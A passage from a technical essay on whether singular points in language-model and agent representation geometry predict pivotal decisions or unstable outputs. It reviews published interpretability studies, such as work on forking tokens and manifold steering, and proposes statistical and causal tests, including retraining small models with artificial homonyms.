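The evidence for hesitation is weaker still, because Curry and colleagues inferred it from the images. An agent that samples its actions from its network's probabilities will sometimes turn away from a coin even if the network gives that action a low probability. The network outputs the probability π(a) of every action a at every step, so one can measure its uncertainty directly as the policy entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a). Curry and colleagues suggest that local dimension correlates with this entropy but do not report the correlation.

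The number of spotlights could explain much of the pattern. Each spotlight adds at least two quantities that vary between screens, its horizontal and vertical position, so the local dimension should rise with the number of spotlights in any network whose activations depend on them, even an untrained one. This would also explain why the dimension fell when two spotlights merged.

The runs probably also sample crowded scenes less densely than simple ones. Two screens with four spotlights each can differ in more ways than two screens with one each, so their vectors are probably further apart. The 50th to 90th neighbours of a crowded scene would then be further away than those of a simple scene, and the two estimates would describe the space at different scales.

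Each estimate also has a sampling error of about a sixth of the dimension, because only 40 neighbours lie between the 50th and the 90th. A true dimension of 9 could easily come out as 7.5 or 10.5, so noise alone could move a vector from one cluster to another. Consecutive screens share many of their neighbours, and so many of their errors, which means noise can look like a rise that lasts several steps.

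Even a real spike in dimension would not locate a singular point, because a smooth region can also have a high dimension. If a run passed from an 8-dimensional region into a 16-dimensional one, only the points where the regions meet would be singular, but the dimension could stay high long afterwards. The rises in slope are more directly relevant to singular points, but Curry and colleagues do not say whether the four vectors that show them come from moments of apparent hesitation.

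### Statistics that would settle it

The 250 runs already contain most of the data needed to test these explanations. Three analyses would help most:

- Average the local dimension at each step before and after a coin, over all the coins the agent collected. Compare it with the average at other steps that have the same number of spotlights and come equally late in a run.
- Correlate local dimension with policy entropy over all steps, after adjusting for the number of spotlights, the step number, the distance to the nearest coin and the distance to the 90th neighbour. The last of these measures how densely the runs sampled that part of the space.
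- Repeat both analyses on the same screens with an untrained network. A pattern that appears there too comes from the images and not from anything the agent learned.

The margin of error should be calculated with each run as one unit, because steps within a run depend on each other. If the 4,500 steps were independent, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.04. With only 250 independent observations, the correlation would have to be about 0.18 for the same chance of detection. The actual threshold is somewhere in between and can be estimated by resampling whole runs.

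But policy entropy does not show how much a choice matters. If two routes around a spotlight are equally good, the agent may take each with 50 per cent probability and get the same reward either way. To test whether a step is a pivot point, one can save the game there, force each possible action in turn, and play on many times after each. The step is a pivot point if the average reward depends strongly on the forced action.

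### The green-square game

Curry and Speranzon used a game with a clearer structure. To win, the agent must be in a green square at some point between steps 92 and 165. In a second version, it must also never enter a red square. The agent finds out its reward only at the end of the run. Its input does not include the time, but the green square is an outline that is filled in during those steps.

The agent's vectors form two clouds, one for the empty square and one for the filled square. In the first version, the direction-based test for singular points, HADES, flagged vectors at the narrow neck of the hourglass that the clouds form. Curry and Speranzon suggest that the neck is a pinch point that the agent must pass through to win.

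The change in the square's appearance is a simpler explanation. Each vector also encodes the ten most recent frames, so for about ten steps after the square fills, the input contains both empty and filled squares. These mixed inputs could form a narrow bridge between the two clouds even if the agent ignored the square. The square also fills at the same step in every run, whatever the agent does. Curry and Speranzon do not report the action probabilities at the flagged vectors or compare successful runs with failed ones.

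A small change to the game could separate these explanations. The square could fill at a random time unrelated to the reward, while a different signal shows when the window opens. If the flagged vectors still appear when the square fills, they reflect what is on the screen. If they appear when the agent has to commit to a route to the square, the link with a decision is more plausible.

### Pivot points in generated text

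Pivot points are easier to identify in text than in the published game runs, because a researcher can return to any position and let the model continue many times. Work on language models uses three related terms:

- A pivotal token sharply changes the probability that the final answer will be correct.
- A forking token sharply changes the probabilities of the possible final answers, whether or not they are correct.
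- A high-entropy token is one that the model drew when many next tokens were plausible.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, gives an example of pivotal tokens from GPT-4o's attempt at a maths problem. GPT-4o's chance of success was 0.31 at the start of the answer, and the report estimated it again after each token, using 529 fresh completions. At one point GPT-4o sampled "negative" (probability 0.31) instead of "product" (0.66), and success became likely. Later it sampled "(a)" (0.12) instead of "(b)" (0.88), and the chance of success fell again. Each of these two tokens changed the chance of success by at least 0.2. The report notes that pivotal tokens are often not mistakes, and can be valid steps towards a method that the model carries out less reliably.

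For a geometric test, the label should belong to the position and not to the token that the model happened to draw. The chance of success before a choice, s, is the average of the chances after it:

s = Σ p_w s_w,

where p_w is the probability of token w and s_w is the chance of success after it. Suppose, as an invented continuation of the example, that s was 0.80 and "(a)" lowered it to 0.40. Then "(b)" would have raised it only to about 0.85. An answer with "(b)" would contain no pivotal token at that position, although the hidden state before the choice was exactly the same. A better measure is the variance of the chance of success across the possible tokens,

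V = Σ p_w (s_w − s)².

In this example V is about 0.022, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.15, whichever token the model draws.

The search method in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* would also miss some pivot points. It splits an answer into ever smaller segments and stops splitting a segment when the chance of success is nearly the same at both ends. If "negative" raises the chance and "(a)" lowers it by the same amount, the search can skip a segment that contains both. This hardly matters for collecting training examples, but a geometric test requires resampling at every position.

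*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) reports forking tokens in GPT-3.5, including single tokens after which the model's confidence in one answer suddenly went from low to high. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, studied them with far more samples. They took 100 multiple-choice questions and two models with eight billion parameters each. At each position in an answer, they tried every next token with a probability of at least 5 per cent, completed the answer many times from each, and combined the results into probabilities for the final answers. They measured the change from one position to the next by the total variation distance,

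TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|,

where p_k and q_k are the probabilities of answer k at the two positions. They counted a fork where this distance exceeded a threshold of 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20. With up to 1,000 completions for each possible token, the probabilities were almost constant over long stretches, with sharp changes at a few positions.

Entropy takes much less compute because it needs no extra completions, but it does not reliably identify forks. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that it can flag positions where the choice makes no difference, such as "company" versus "company's". It can also miss important choices. The choice between "(a)" and "(b)" in the GPT-4o example has an entropy of about 0.53 bits, roughly half that of a coin toss.

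Another difficulty is that forks can occur at very common tokens, so any unusual geometry there could reflect frequency or grammar. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) describes a method that branches a model's reasoning at selected positions. On a set of competition maths problems, 83 per cent of the branching points came just after or in the middle of a key step, and the most common tokens there included digits, "=" and "+". In three school-level problems from *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), the model went wrong after drawing a comma, a full stop or the word "The". Tokens at forks also probably overlap little with the flagged vocabulary entries, which are mostly less common words and fragments.

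### Uncertainty and the geometry of hidden states

The closest evidence on individual positions concerns how sharply the path of hidden states bends. In *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) took the vector from each position's hidden state to the next and measured the angle between consecutive vectors. They then compared the average of three angles with the entropy of the next-token distribution in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. The correlation was positive and peaked at about 0.15 in the middle layers, so bending explained at most about 2 per cent of the variation in entropy.

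King and colleagues found that, in the layers where the path was straightest, bending predicted entropy better than the length of the hidden states or the distance between them. As a further control, they ran a regression to check whether bending adds information beyond token frequency. In Pythia-2.8B, the link between bending and entropy was weak early in training and grew as training straightened the paths. When they altered hidden states directly, entropy reliably followed the change in bending only if the alteration lay along the directions of the recent path.

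This result does not concern singular points, since a path can turn sharply on a flat surface. A sharp turn also does not necessarily mark a decision. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) found that easily predicted words at sharp turns in the path were often words such as "and", "as" and "that", which open a new part of a sentence.

Mabrok measured the gap between the scores of the two most probable tokens and found that its rank correlation with entropy was between −0.16 and −0.23 in six models. Both quantities come from the same list of scores, so this correlation is weak evidence about the shape of the cloud of hidden states. Mabrok also cites Ferrara and colleagues, who found a correlation between the dimension of GPT-2's hidden states and its prediction loss.

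No general formula can give entropy from dimension, as *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) argues. Multiplying every hidden state by the same positive number leaves the dimension unchanged. But a number close to zero makes the next-token probabilities nearly equal, which brings the entropy close to its maximum, while a very large number generally brings the entropy close to zero. Dimension and entropy may still be correlated in a trained model, where the scale of the hidden states is fixed, but researchers have to establish this separately for each model.

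Most of the work on local dimension averages over far too much text to detect a change at a decision:

- *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found dimensions between 5 and 38. Among Llama models, those with a lower dimension in the last layer tended to be more accurate, but it calls dimension only "a weak proxy" for how well a model generalises.
- *Less is More* (2025) used average local dimension to follow training, including the onset of overfitting.
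- *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) collected hidden states from answers to 50 maths problems, with at most 30 tokens per answer. It computed one dimension for each layer, from the 20 nearest neighbours of each state.
- *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (2026) scores whole responses, on the idea that hidden states spread in more directions when a response is uncertain.

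In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) located decision points by resampling. In one example, Llama-3.2 3B had to work out the profit or loss on a book. When it wrote the word "loss", the most likely final answer changed from the correct 3 per cent profit to a 3 per cent loss. Adding a fixed vector to the hidden states often led the model to the correct answer before this word, but almost never after it.

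Across positions in this example, the success of the added vector correlated with the probability that the model would reach the correct answer unaided (0.57, with an average of 0.64 over four examples). Zur and colleagues interpret this as a link with uncertainty, but a high probability of one answer is different from uncertainty. Nearby positions also depend on each other, so a single sharp drop in both quantities can produce much of the correlation.

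They also trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, to predict the probabilities of the final answers in ten examples. Its error was 0.11, compared with 0.19 for a probe that used another model's hidden states for the same text and 0.85 for a rule that always chose the most common answer. This suggests that a model's hidden states contain information about its possible answers that is harder to extract from the text alone. But a linear probe uses only a state's location, so it would work equally well if the states lay on a smooth surface.

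### Testing whether geometry predicts pivots

A direct test would measure the geometry before the model draws a token and ask whether it helps to predict how much the choice will matter. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose questions that the model answers correctly between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* uses this range because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard questions.
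2. Generate one answer per question. At each position, complete the answer many times from every plausible next token, and compute V.
3. Take the hidden state from which the model computes the next-token probabilities at that position. In each layer, measure its local dimension and test for a change of slope in its growth curve.
4. On half of the questions, fit a baseline that predicts V from entropy, the gap between the top two tokens, their frequency, grammatical role, position in the answer, and the length of the hidden state.
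5. Add the geometric measures, and see whether the predictions improve on the other half.

The timing in step 3 matters because any new token moves the hidden state, whether or not it is a pivot, so a change in geometry after the choice would be hard to interpret.

The neighbours in step 3 should come from answers to other questions, just as an agent's neighbours should come from other runs. Otherwise the test could flag the position where completions diverge even if the choice there made no difference.

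A position where one token has a probability of 99 per cent can hardly be a pivot, because the alternatives are too rare to affect the average outcome. Any measure that correlates with entropy will therefore appear to predict pivots. The most informative comparisons are between positions with similar entropy, because they test whether geometry distinguishes a choice between "company" and "company's" from an equally uncertain choice that changes the answer.

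The test needs many completions. Bigelow and colleagues found that two independent estimates of the answer probabilities, each based on 200 completions per token, typically differed by a total variation distance of about 0.044. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of completions, so with 20 completions per token it would be about 0.14, which is above their lowest threshold for a fork. Their smoothing method reduces the computation needed, but at the largest forks it was slightly less accurate than the raw data.

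It also needs many questions. Only 21 questions contributed to the analysis of forks above 0.20. With one fork per question and five matched positions for each, 21 forks could reveal a difference in geometry of about 0.67 standard deviations, and 100 forks could reveal a difference of 0.31. Finding 100 forks would take roughly 480 similar questions and, at Bigelow and colleagues' rate of token use, about 4 billion tokens for one model.

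If local dimension improves the predictions but a change of slope adds nothing, pivots would be associated with higher or lower dimension and not with singular points. If neither helps, a linear probe trained to predict V from the hidden states would show whether they contain the information. A successful probe would mean that pivots depend on a state's position, with no detectable contribution from the shape of the space around it.

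## How to test whether the geometry causes the behaviour

Even if flagged tokens had less stable outputs than well-matched controls, training could have caused both the odd geometry and the odd outputs. For example, a word that occurs mostly in duplicated web pages gets many nearly identical updates. These could move its embedding to an unusual position while leaving the layers with little training on the word in other contexts. Matching on frequency would not rule this out, because the word is as common as its controls. Matching accounts only for causes that researchers have measured, so they have to change the geometry to test whether it affects behaviour. They can move the token's vector, change the vectors around it, or change the training that produced their positions.

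### Moving the vector

The researcher replaces a flagged token's embedding e with e + su, where u is the vector of length 1 that points from e towards the average of its 20 nearest neighbours. The researcher increases the distance s in small steps, keeping the weights and the rest of the prompt fixed, and at each step records the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the new next-token distribution and the original one. The divergence is 0 at s = 0 and, because the network is smooth, grows roughly as s² over short distances. Its square root therefore grows roughly linearly at first, and the slope measures how sensitive the model is to the token's position.

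Each matched control needs the same walk towards its own neighbours, and every token also needs walks of equal length in random directions. GPT-2 has 68 manifold rejections. With five controls for each, 20 prompts, 50 steps and 21 directions, the test requires about 8.6 million short runs, which is feasible for such a small model.

If a singular point makes outputs unstable, the slopes should be steeper at flagged tokens than at controls, and the difference should fade once the vector reaches a place where the volume growth test no longer rejects. If the geometry has no influence, the two sets of curves should overlap. If the curves for flagged tokens are steeper even where the test does not reject, that would suggest that some other property of the region is responsible.

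Overlapping curves would be strong evidence against the causal claim. Steeper curves would not establish it, because they would only add another correlation, between the geometry and the function the model computes, and training could have produced both.

The walk also has practical pitfalls. GPT-2 uses the same vector to score the token as a possible output, so the researcher must move only the input copy. A straight shift changes the vector's length too, which a rotation avoids. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated a hidden state a through an angle α towards a direction d:

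a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · |a| · d⊥/|d⊥|,

where d⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to a. The length stays the same at every angle.

Their results also show why random directions alone are a poor control. When they rotated early hidden states, the effect on the output differed between directions by a factor of up to about 70. In Gemma-2-9B, rotating towards "wealth" or "gender" generally had more effect than rotating in a random direction. The direction from a token to its neighbours probably also carries meaning, so the output could look unusually sensitive to it even at an ordinary token. Fairer comparisons are walks from the matched controls and directions given by the differences between randomly paired embeddings, which follow the overall spread of the cloud but represent no particular concept.

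A moved vector also no longer matches any token, and the model may respond to how unusual it is. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that models can recognise such disturbances, and speculates that models do this by tracking how far a state is from the states they expect. The controls have the same problem, so its effect should largely cancel out unless flagged tokens start closer to the edge of the cloud of token vectors.

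### Stable regions and the barriers between them

Existing experiments suggest the curves will not stay straight for long. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took two prompts with final hidden states a and b after the first layer. They ran the first prompt with a replaced by a + t(b − a), for 50 values of t from 0 to 1. When the prompts were unrelated, the state after the last layer hardly changed when t was near 0 or 1, but changed abruptly somewhere in between. For similar prompts, such as two ending in "mist" and "dust", it changed at a fairly steady rate.

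Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training, and the curves were almost straight in models with random weights. Janiak and colleagues did not see this pattern in Gemma models, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found regions of little change in Gemma-2-9B.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) drew a circle through a hidden state, centred on the origin so that every vector on it had the same length. They passed the circle's points through one or more layers and measured how fast the output changed with the angle. The output changed slowly around natural states and fastest about 90 degrees away from them.

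On circles through two natural states, a barrier of fast movement separated the two states. Pairs of synthetic states, such as random draws with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones, lay in a single slow region. Barrier height distinguished natural from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Crossing a barrier can change behaviour. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues moved the state of a single token into the region typical of refusals, and the model refused a harmless request. They also steered a model from English to Chinese by adding a vector to its hidden states. Compared with using a fixed strength for the vector, adjusting the strength so that each state landed in the region for Chinese reduced non-Chinese tokens by 19 per cent and increased Chinese tokens by 4 per cent.

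These barriers differ from singular points. Researchers locate them from the model's response, without examining how other states are arranged, and they lie between natural states, whereas a flagged token is one of the data points. If flagged tokens resemble typical hidden states, they will be where the output changes slowly, so their initial slopes will be low. A token could still be fragile because a barrier is nearby, so the experiment should record both the initial slope and the distance to the first jump.

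Finlayson and colleagues interpret their results as error correction, in which successive layers bring unusual states back towards ordinary ones. If they are right, part of any shift in a state will disappear before it reaches the output. Measuring the shift at several layers would show whether this happens.

### Curved paths compared with straight lines

Other experiments have tested the cloud's shape by comparing paths that follow it with paths that cut across it. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the hidden states for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, which formed a loop for the days of the week. They then moved the hidden state from one day to another along either the curve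 or a straight line, passing through 50 points.

The probability passed through the days in order along the curved path, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight one. Wurgaft and colleagues scored each path by how far its outputs strayed from a curve fitted to the model's ordinary outputs. For weekdays, the score was 0.34 on the curved path and 0.93 on the straight path. Across four tasks (weekdays, months, letters and ages), following the curved path lowered the score by an average factor of 2.8.

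They also worked backwards, searching for hidden states that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. For weekdays, the states they found followed the original curve with an R² of 0.77, against 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24.

Part of this success follows from the method. The curve includes the average state for each day, so a path from Monday to Thursday passes through the states that normally lead to "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". The experiment confirms that a hidden state's position affects the output, but it does not show that the shape of the cloud around that position has an effect of its own. The fitted curves are also smooth by construction, so they cannot contain a singular point.

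A common cause could also explain the match between geometry and behaviour. Wurgaft and colleagues cite evidence that the statistics of the training text shape these curves. They reply that the match also holds when a prompt arranges arbitrary words on a new 5 × 5 grid, which the model could not have learned in training. But the statistics of that prompt could have shaped both the hidden states and the outputs. A follow-up, *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), learns the curved surface from data without labels. It evaluates paths with the same score and the same kind of output curve, so it does not independently check the measure.

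In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in Llama-3.2-1B. The model read long lists of random numbers and learned to predict their distribution. The researchers then moved its last-layer states from those for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700, along either a straight line or a curved path. On the straight line, the predictions were far too spread out by the time their mean reached 500, while the curved path largely preserved the spread.

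A wide spread can also occur naturally, though. When the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predictions also widened, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Comparing the two paths is informative only where the cloud bends, because they nearly coincide where it is locally flat, as *PersonaManifold* (2026) found for some pairs of personas.

In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) came closer to the experiment that singular points require, because they changed one geometric property and held another fixed. They asked three models 144 questions about which month comes a certain number of months after another. At the last position, they replaced the hidden state's direction with the average direction for a different answer, while keeping the hidden state's length the same. This shifted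 the models towards the new answer, but only in roughly the last third of the layers. Changing only the length did not produce this shift in any layer.

Changing only the direction at the month and interval words also failed in every layer. Haim and McNamee conclude that researchers can decode geometric structure from early layers, but that this structure does not control the prediction.

The failure of length is almost inevitable, because these models normalise hidden states before each step that uses them. The failure at the input words is harder to interpret. Adding a vector to those words also changes their direction, and it did change the answer in early layers. Replacing the whole direction with an average may have erased other information the model needed. Even so, the study shows that geometry can be clearly present in a model without controlling its output, and the same may be true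 of singular points.

### Changing the surroundings

What makes a point singular is the arrangement of the points around it. The most direct test of the causal claim is therefore to change those other points and leave the token's own vector in place:

1. Choose a flagged token and a prompt that contains it but none of its 200 nearest neighbours.
2. Move or delete the neighbours' input vectors until the test no longer flags the token.
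3. Run the prompt before and after the change, and compare the next-token probabilities.

One can also do the reverse and rearrange the neighbours of an ordinary token until the test flags it.

The probabilities will stay the same, provided that the output vectors w do not change. The model looks up only the vectors of tokens in the prompt, so the hidden states stay the same, and so does the score w · h + b of every possible next token. This follows from the architecture, so running the experiment only checks the code. The result agrees with a non-causal account and contradicts a causal account on which the geometry acts while the model runs, because that account predicts that the probabilities will change.

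GPT-2 does not meet this condition, and neither do some other small models with a shared table, such as OLMo-1B and the two smaller Qwen2 models that Janiak and colleagues tested. In these models, moving a neighbour also changes its score as a possible next token, so the researcher has to keep an unaltered copy of the table for the output step.

Deleting tokens from the output would also be misleading, because it would raise the probability of every other token. If the deleted tokens had a total probability of 2 per cent, the other probabilities would be multiplied by about 1.02. Longer responses need care because the model may sample an altered token and then take it as input. If the altered tokens have a total probability of 0.1 per cent at each step, this will happen in about 10 per cent of 100-token responses.

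In a trained model with fixed output weights, changing the geometry alone does not change what the model does, which contradicts the strongest claim about singular points. Moving a token's own vector can change the output, but this happens because the vector is part of the input.

The same reasoning applies to hidden states. The neighbours that make a hidden state look singular come from other texts, which the model is not reading at the time. For an agent, they come from other runs. A pinch in either point cloud therefore cannot directly affect the model's current choice.

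Any influence must therefore have acted during training, which adjusted the model's layers to all these vectors together. This is plausible, because an update that improves the response to one token also changes the response to nearby tokens. If the layers must respond steeply to separate crowded tokens with unrelated meanings, that steepness remains in the weights after training.

The work on stable regions is consistent with this account. Models with random weights lack stable regions, and barriers separate natural states but not synthetic ones. These findings suggest that training fits the function closely to the places where states occur, but they do not show that singular points have any effect beyond that of crowding.

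### Changing the training

Robinson and colleagues leave open whether singular points come from features of language or from artefacts of training. An experiment with artificial homonyms could help answer this, and could also test whether behaviour follows the geometry. Arora and colleagues merged random pairs of words to study older word vectors, and the same technique would work in a small language model:

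1. Choose 200 pairs of unrelated words of similar frequency, such as "banana" and "treaty", each of which is a single token.
2. Replace both words in each pair with one new token throughout the training text.
3. Prepare another version of the text that merges 200 pairs of near-synonyms instead, and a version with no merged words.
4. Train ten models on each version, using different random starting weights.
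5. Test each merged token for irregular geometry, and measure how much small edits to a prompt change the model's predictions.

The near-synonyms are a control for frequency, because merging two words makes a more common token whether or not it is ambiguous.

Training all 30 models would take only about nine hours at 10¹⁴ operations per second. By a common rule of thumb, a model with 30 million parameters needs about 600 million tokens of text. Training it takes roughly 6 × 30 million × 600 million, or about 10¹⁷, operations, which would take about 18 minutes at that speed.

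The test needs several models because a result from just one might be an accident. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) found that attention heads vary considerably between retrained copies of a model, although the hidden states they contribute to are more consistent.

The 200 homonyms in ten models give 2,000 cases. A test that falsely flags one token in a thousand would flag about two of them by chance, and would flag seven or more less than 1 per cent of the time if the cases were independent. If the test flags homonyms no more often than merged synonyms, ambiguity probably does not create singular points, at least in models of this size.

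To find out what the behaviour follows, one can fit

Sᵢⱼ = aᵢ + bⱼ + βFᵢⱼ + error,

where Sᵢⱼ is the instability of homonym i in model j, and Fᵢⱼ is 1 if the test flags that homonym in that model and 0 otherwise. The constant aᵢ covers everything that stays the same about a homonym, including its ambiguity and frequency, and bⱼ covers differences between models. A causal account predicts a positive β, which would mean that the same homonym is less stable in models where its geometry is irregular. If behaviour follows ambiguity alone, β will be close to zero, but homonyms will be less stable than merged synonyms whether or not the test flags them.

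The sensitivity of this comparison depends on how many homonyms the test flags. If it flags a tenth of them, the experiment could detect a difference of about 0.21 standard deviations. If it flags only one in a thousand, there will be two flagged cases, which is too few for a useful comparison. The embedding might also be regular because later layers use context to separate the meanings, so the researcher should test the hidden states as well.

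Even a positive β would not be conclusive, since the random starting weights could affect both the geometry and the rest of the network. To remove this doubt, the researcher has to set the geometry directly. One can position a homonym's embedding and those of 50 words related to each of its meanings, then freeze them while training adjusts everything else. Three arrangements would be useful:

- **Pinch:** both groups of words come right up to the homonym from different sides.
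- **Gap:** the groups stop short and leave empty space around it.
- **Crowded patch:** the words are as close as in the pinch, but they mix and spread evenly over one smooth patch.

The text, the ambiguity and the starting values of all the other weights are the same in each arrangement. If the pinch produces less stable outputs than both alternatives, its shape must have had an effect through training. If the pinch and the crowded patch produce equally unstable outputs, crowding is the better explanation.

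### From results to a verdict

The table below combines these experiments with the earlier tests. It leaves out the change of surroundings because its result is the same under every verdict. If the columns point to different verdicts, the frozen arrangements should count most, because they are the only tests in which the researcher sets the geometry and holds the text fixed. However, they show what a pinch can do in a small model, so a verdict on the flagged tokens of a larger model also needs the evidence in the other columns.

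An estimation artefact can still coincide with unusual behaviour, as might happen with a cluster of undertrained tokens, so any result is possible in the last three columns of the artefact row.

| Verdict | Checks on estimation | Flagged tokens and matched controls | Moving the vector | Frozen arrangements in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation artefact | Smooth synthetic vocabularies produce as many flags, or the flags vanish when the radii change slightly | Any result | Any result | Any result |
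| Real but inert | Flags exceed those in synthetic vocabularies and recur in retrained models | No difference in outputs or attention | Curves overlap | Pinch, gap and crowded patch give equally stable outputs |
| Marker of another cause | As for "real but inert" | Flagged tokens differ, but often less after adjusting for training frequency, ambiguity or crowding | Curves for flagged tokens are steeper even where the test finds nothing | Pinch is no less stable than the crowded patch |
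| Cause, acting through training | As for "real but inert" | Flagged tokens still differ after every adjustment | Curves for flagged tokens are steeper only near the flagged position | Pinch is less stable than both the gap and the crowded patch |
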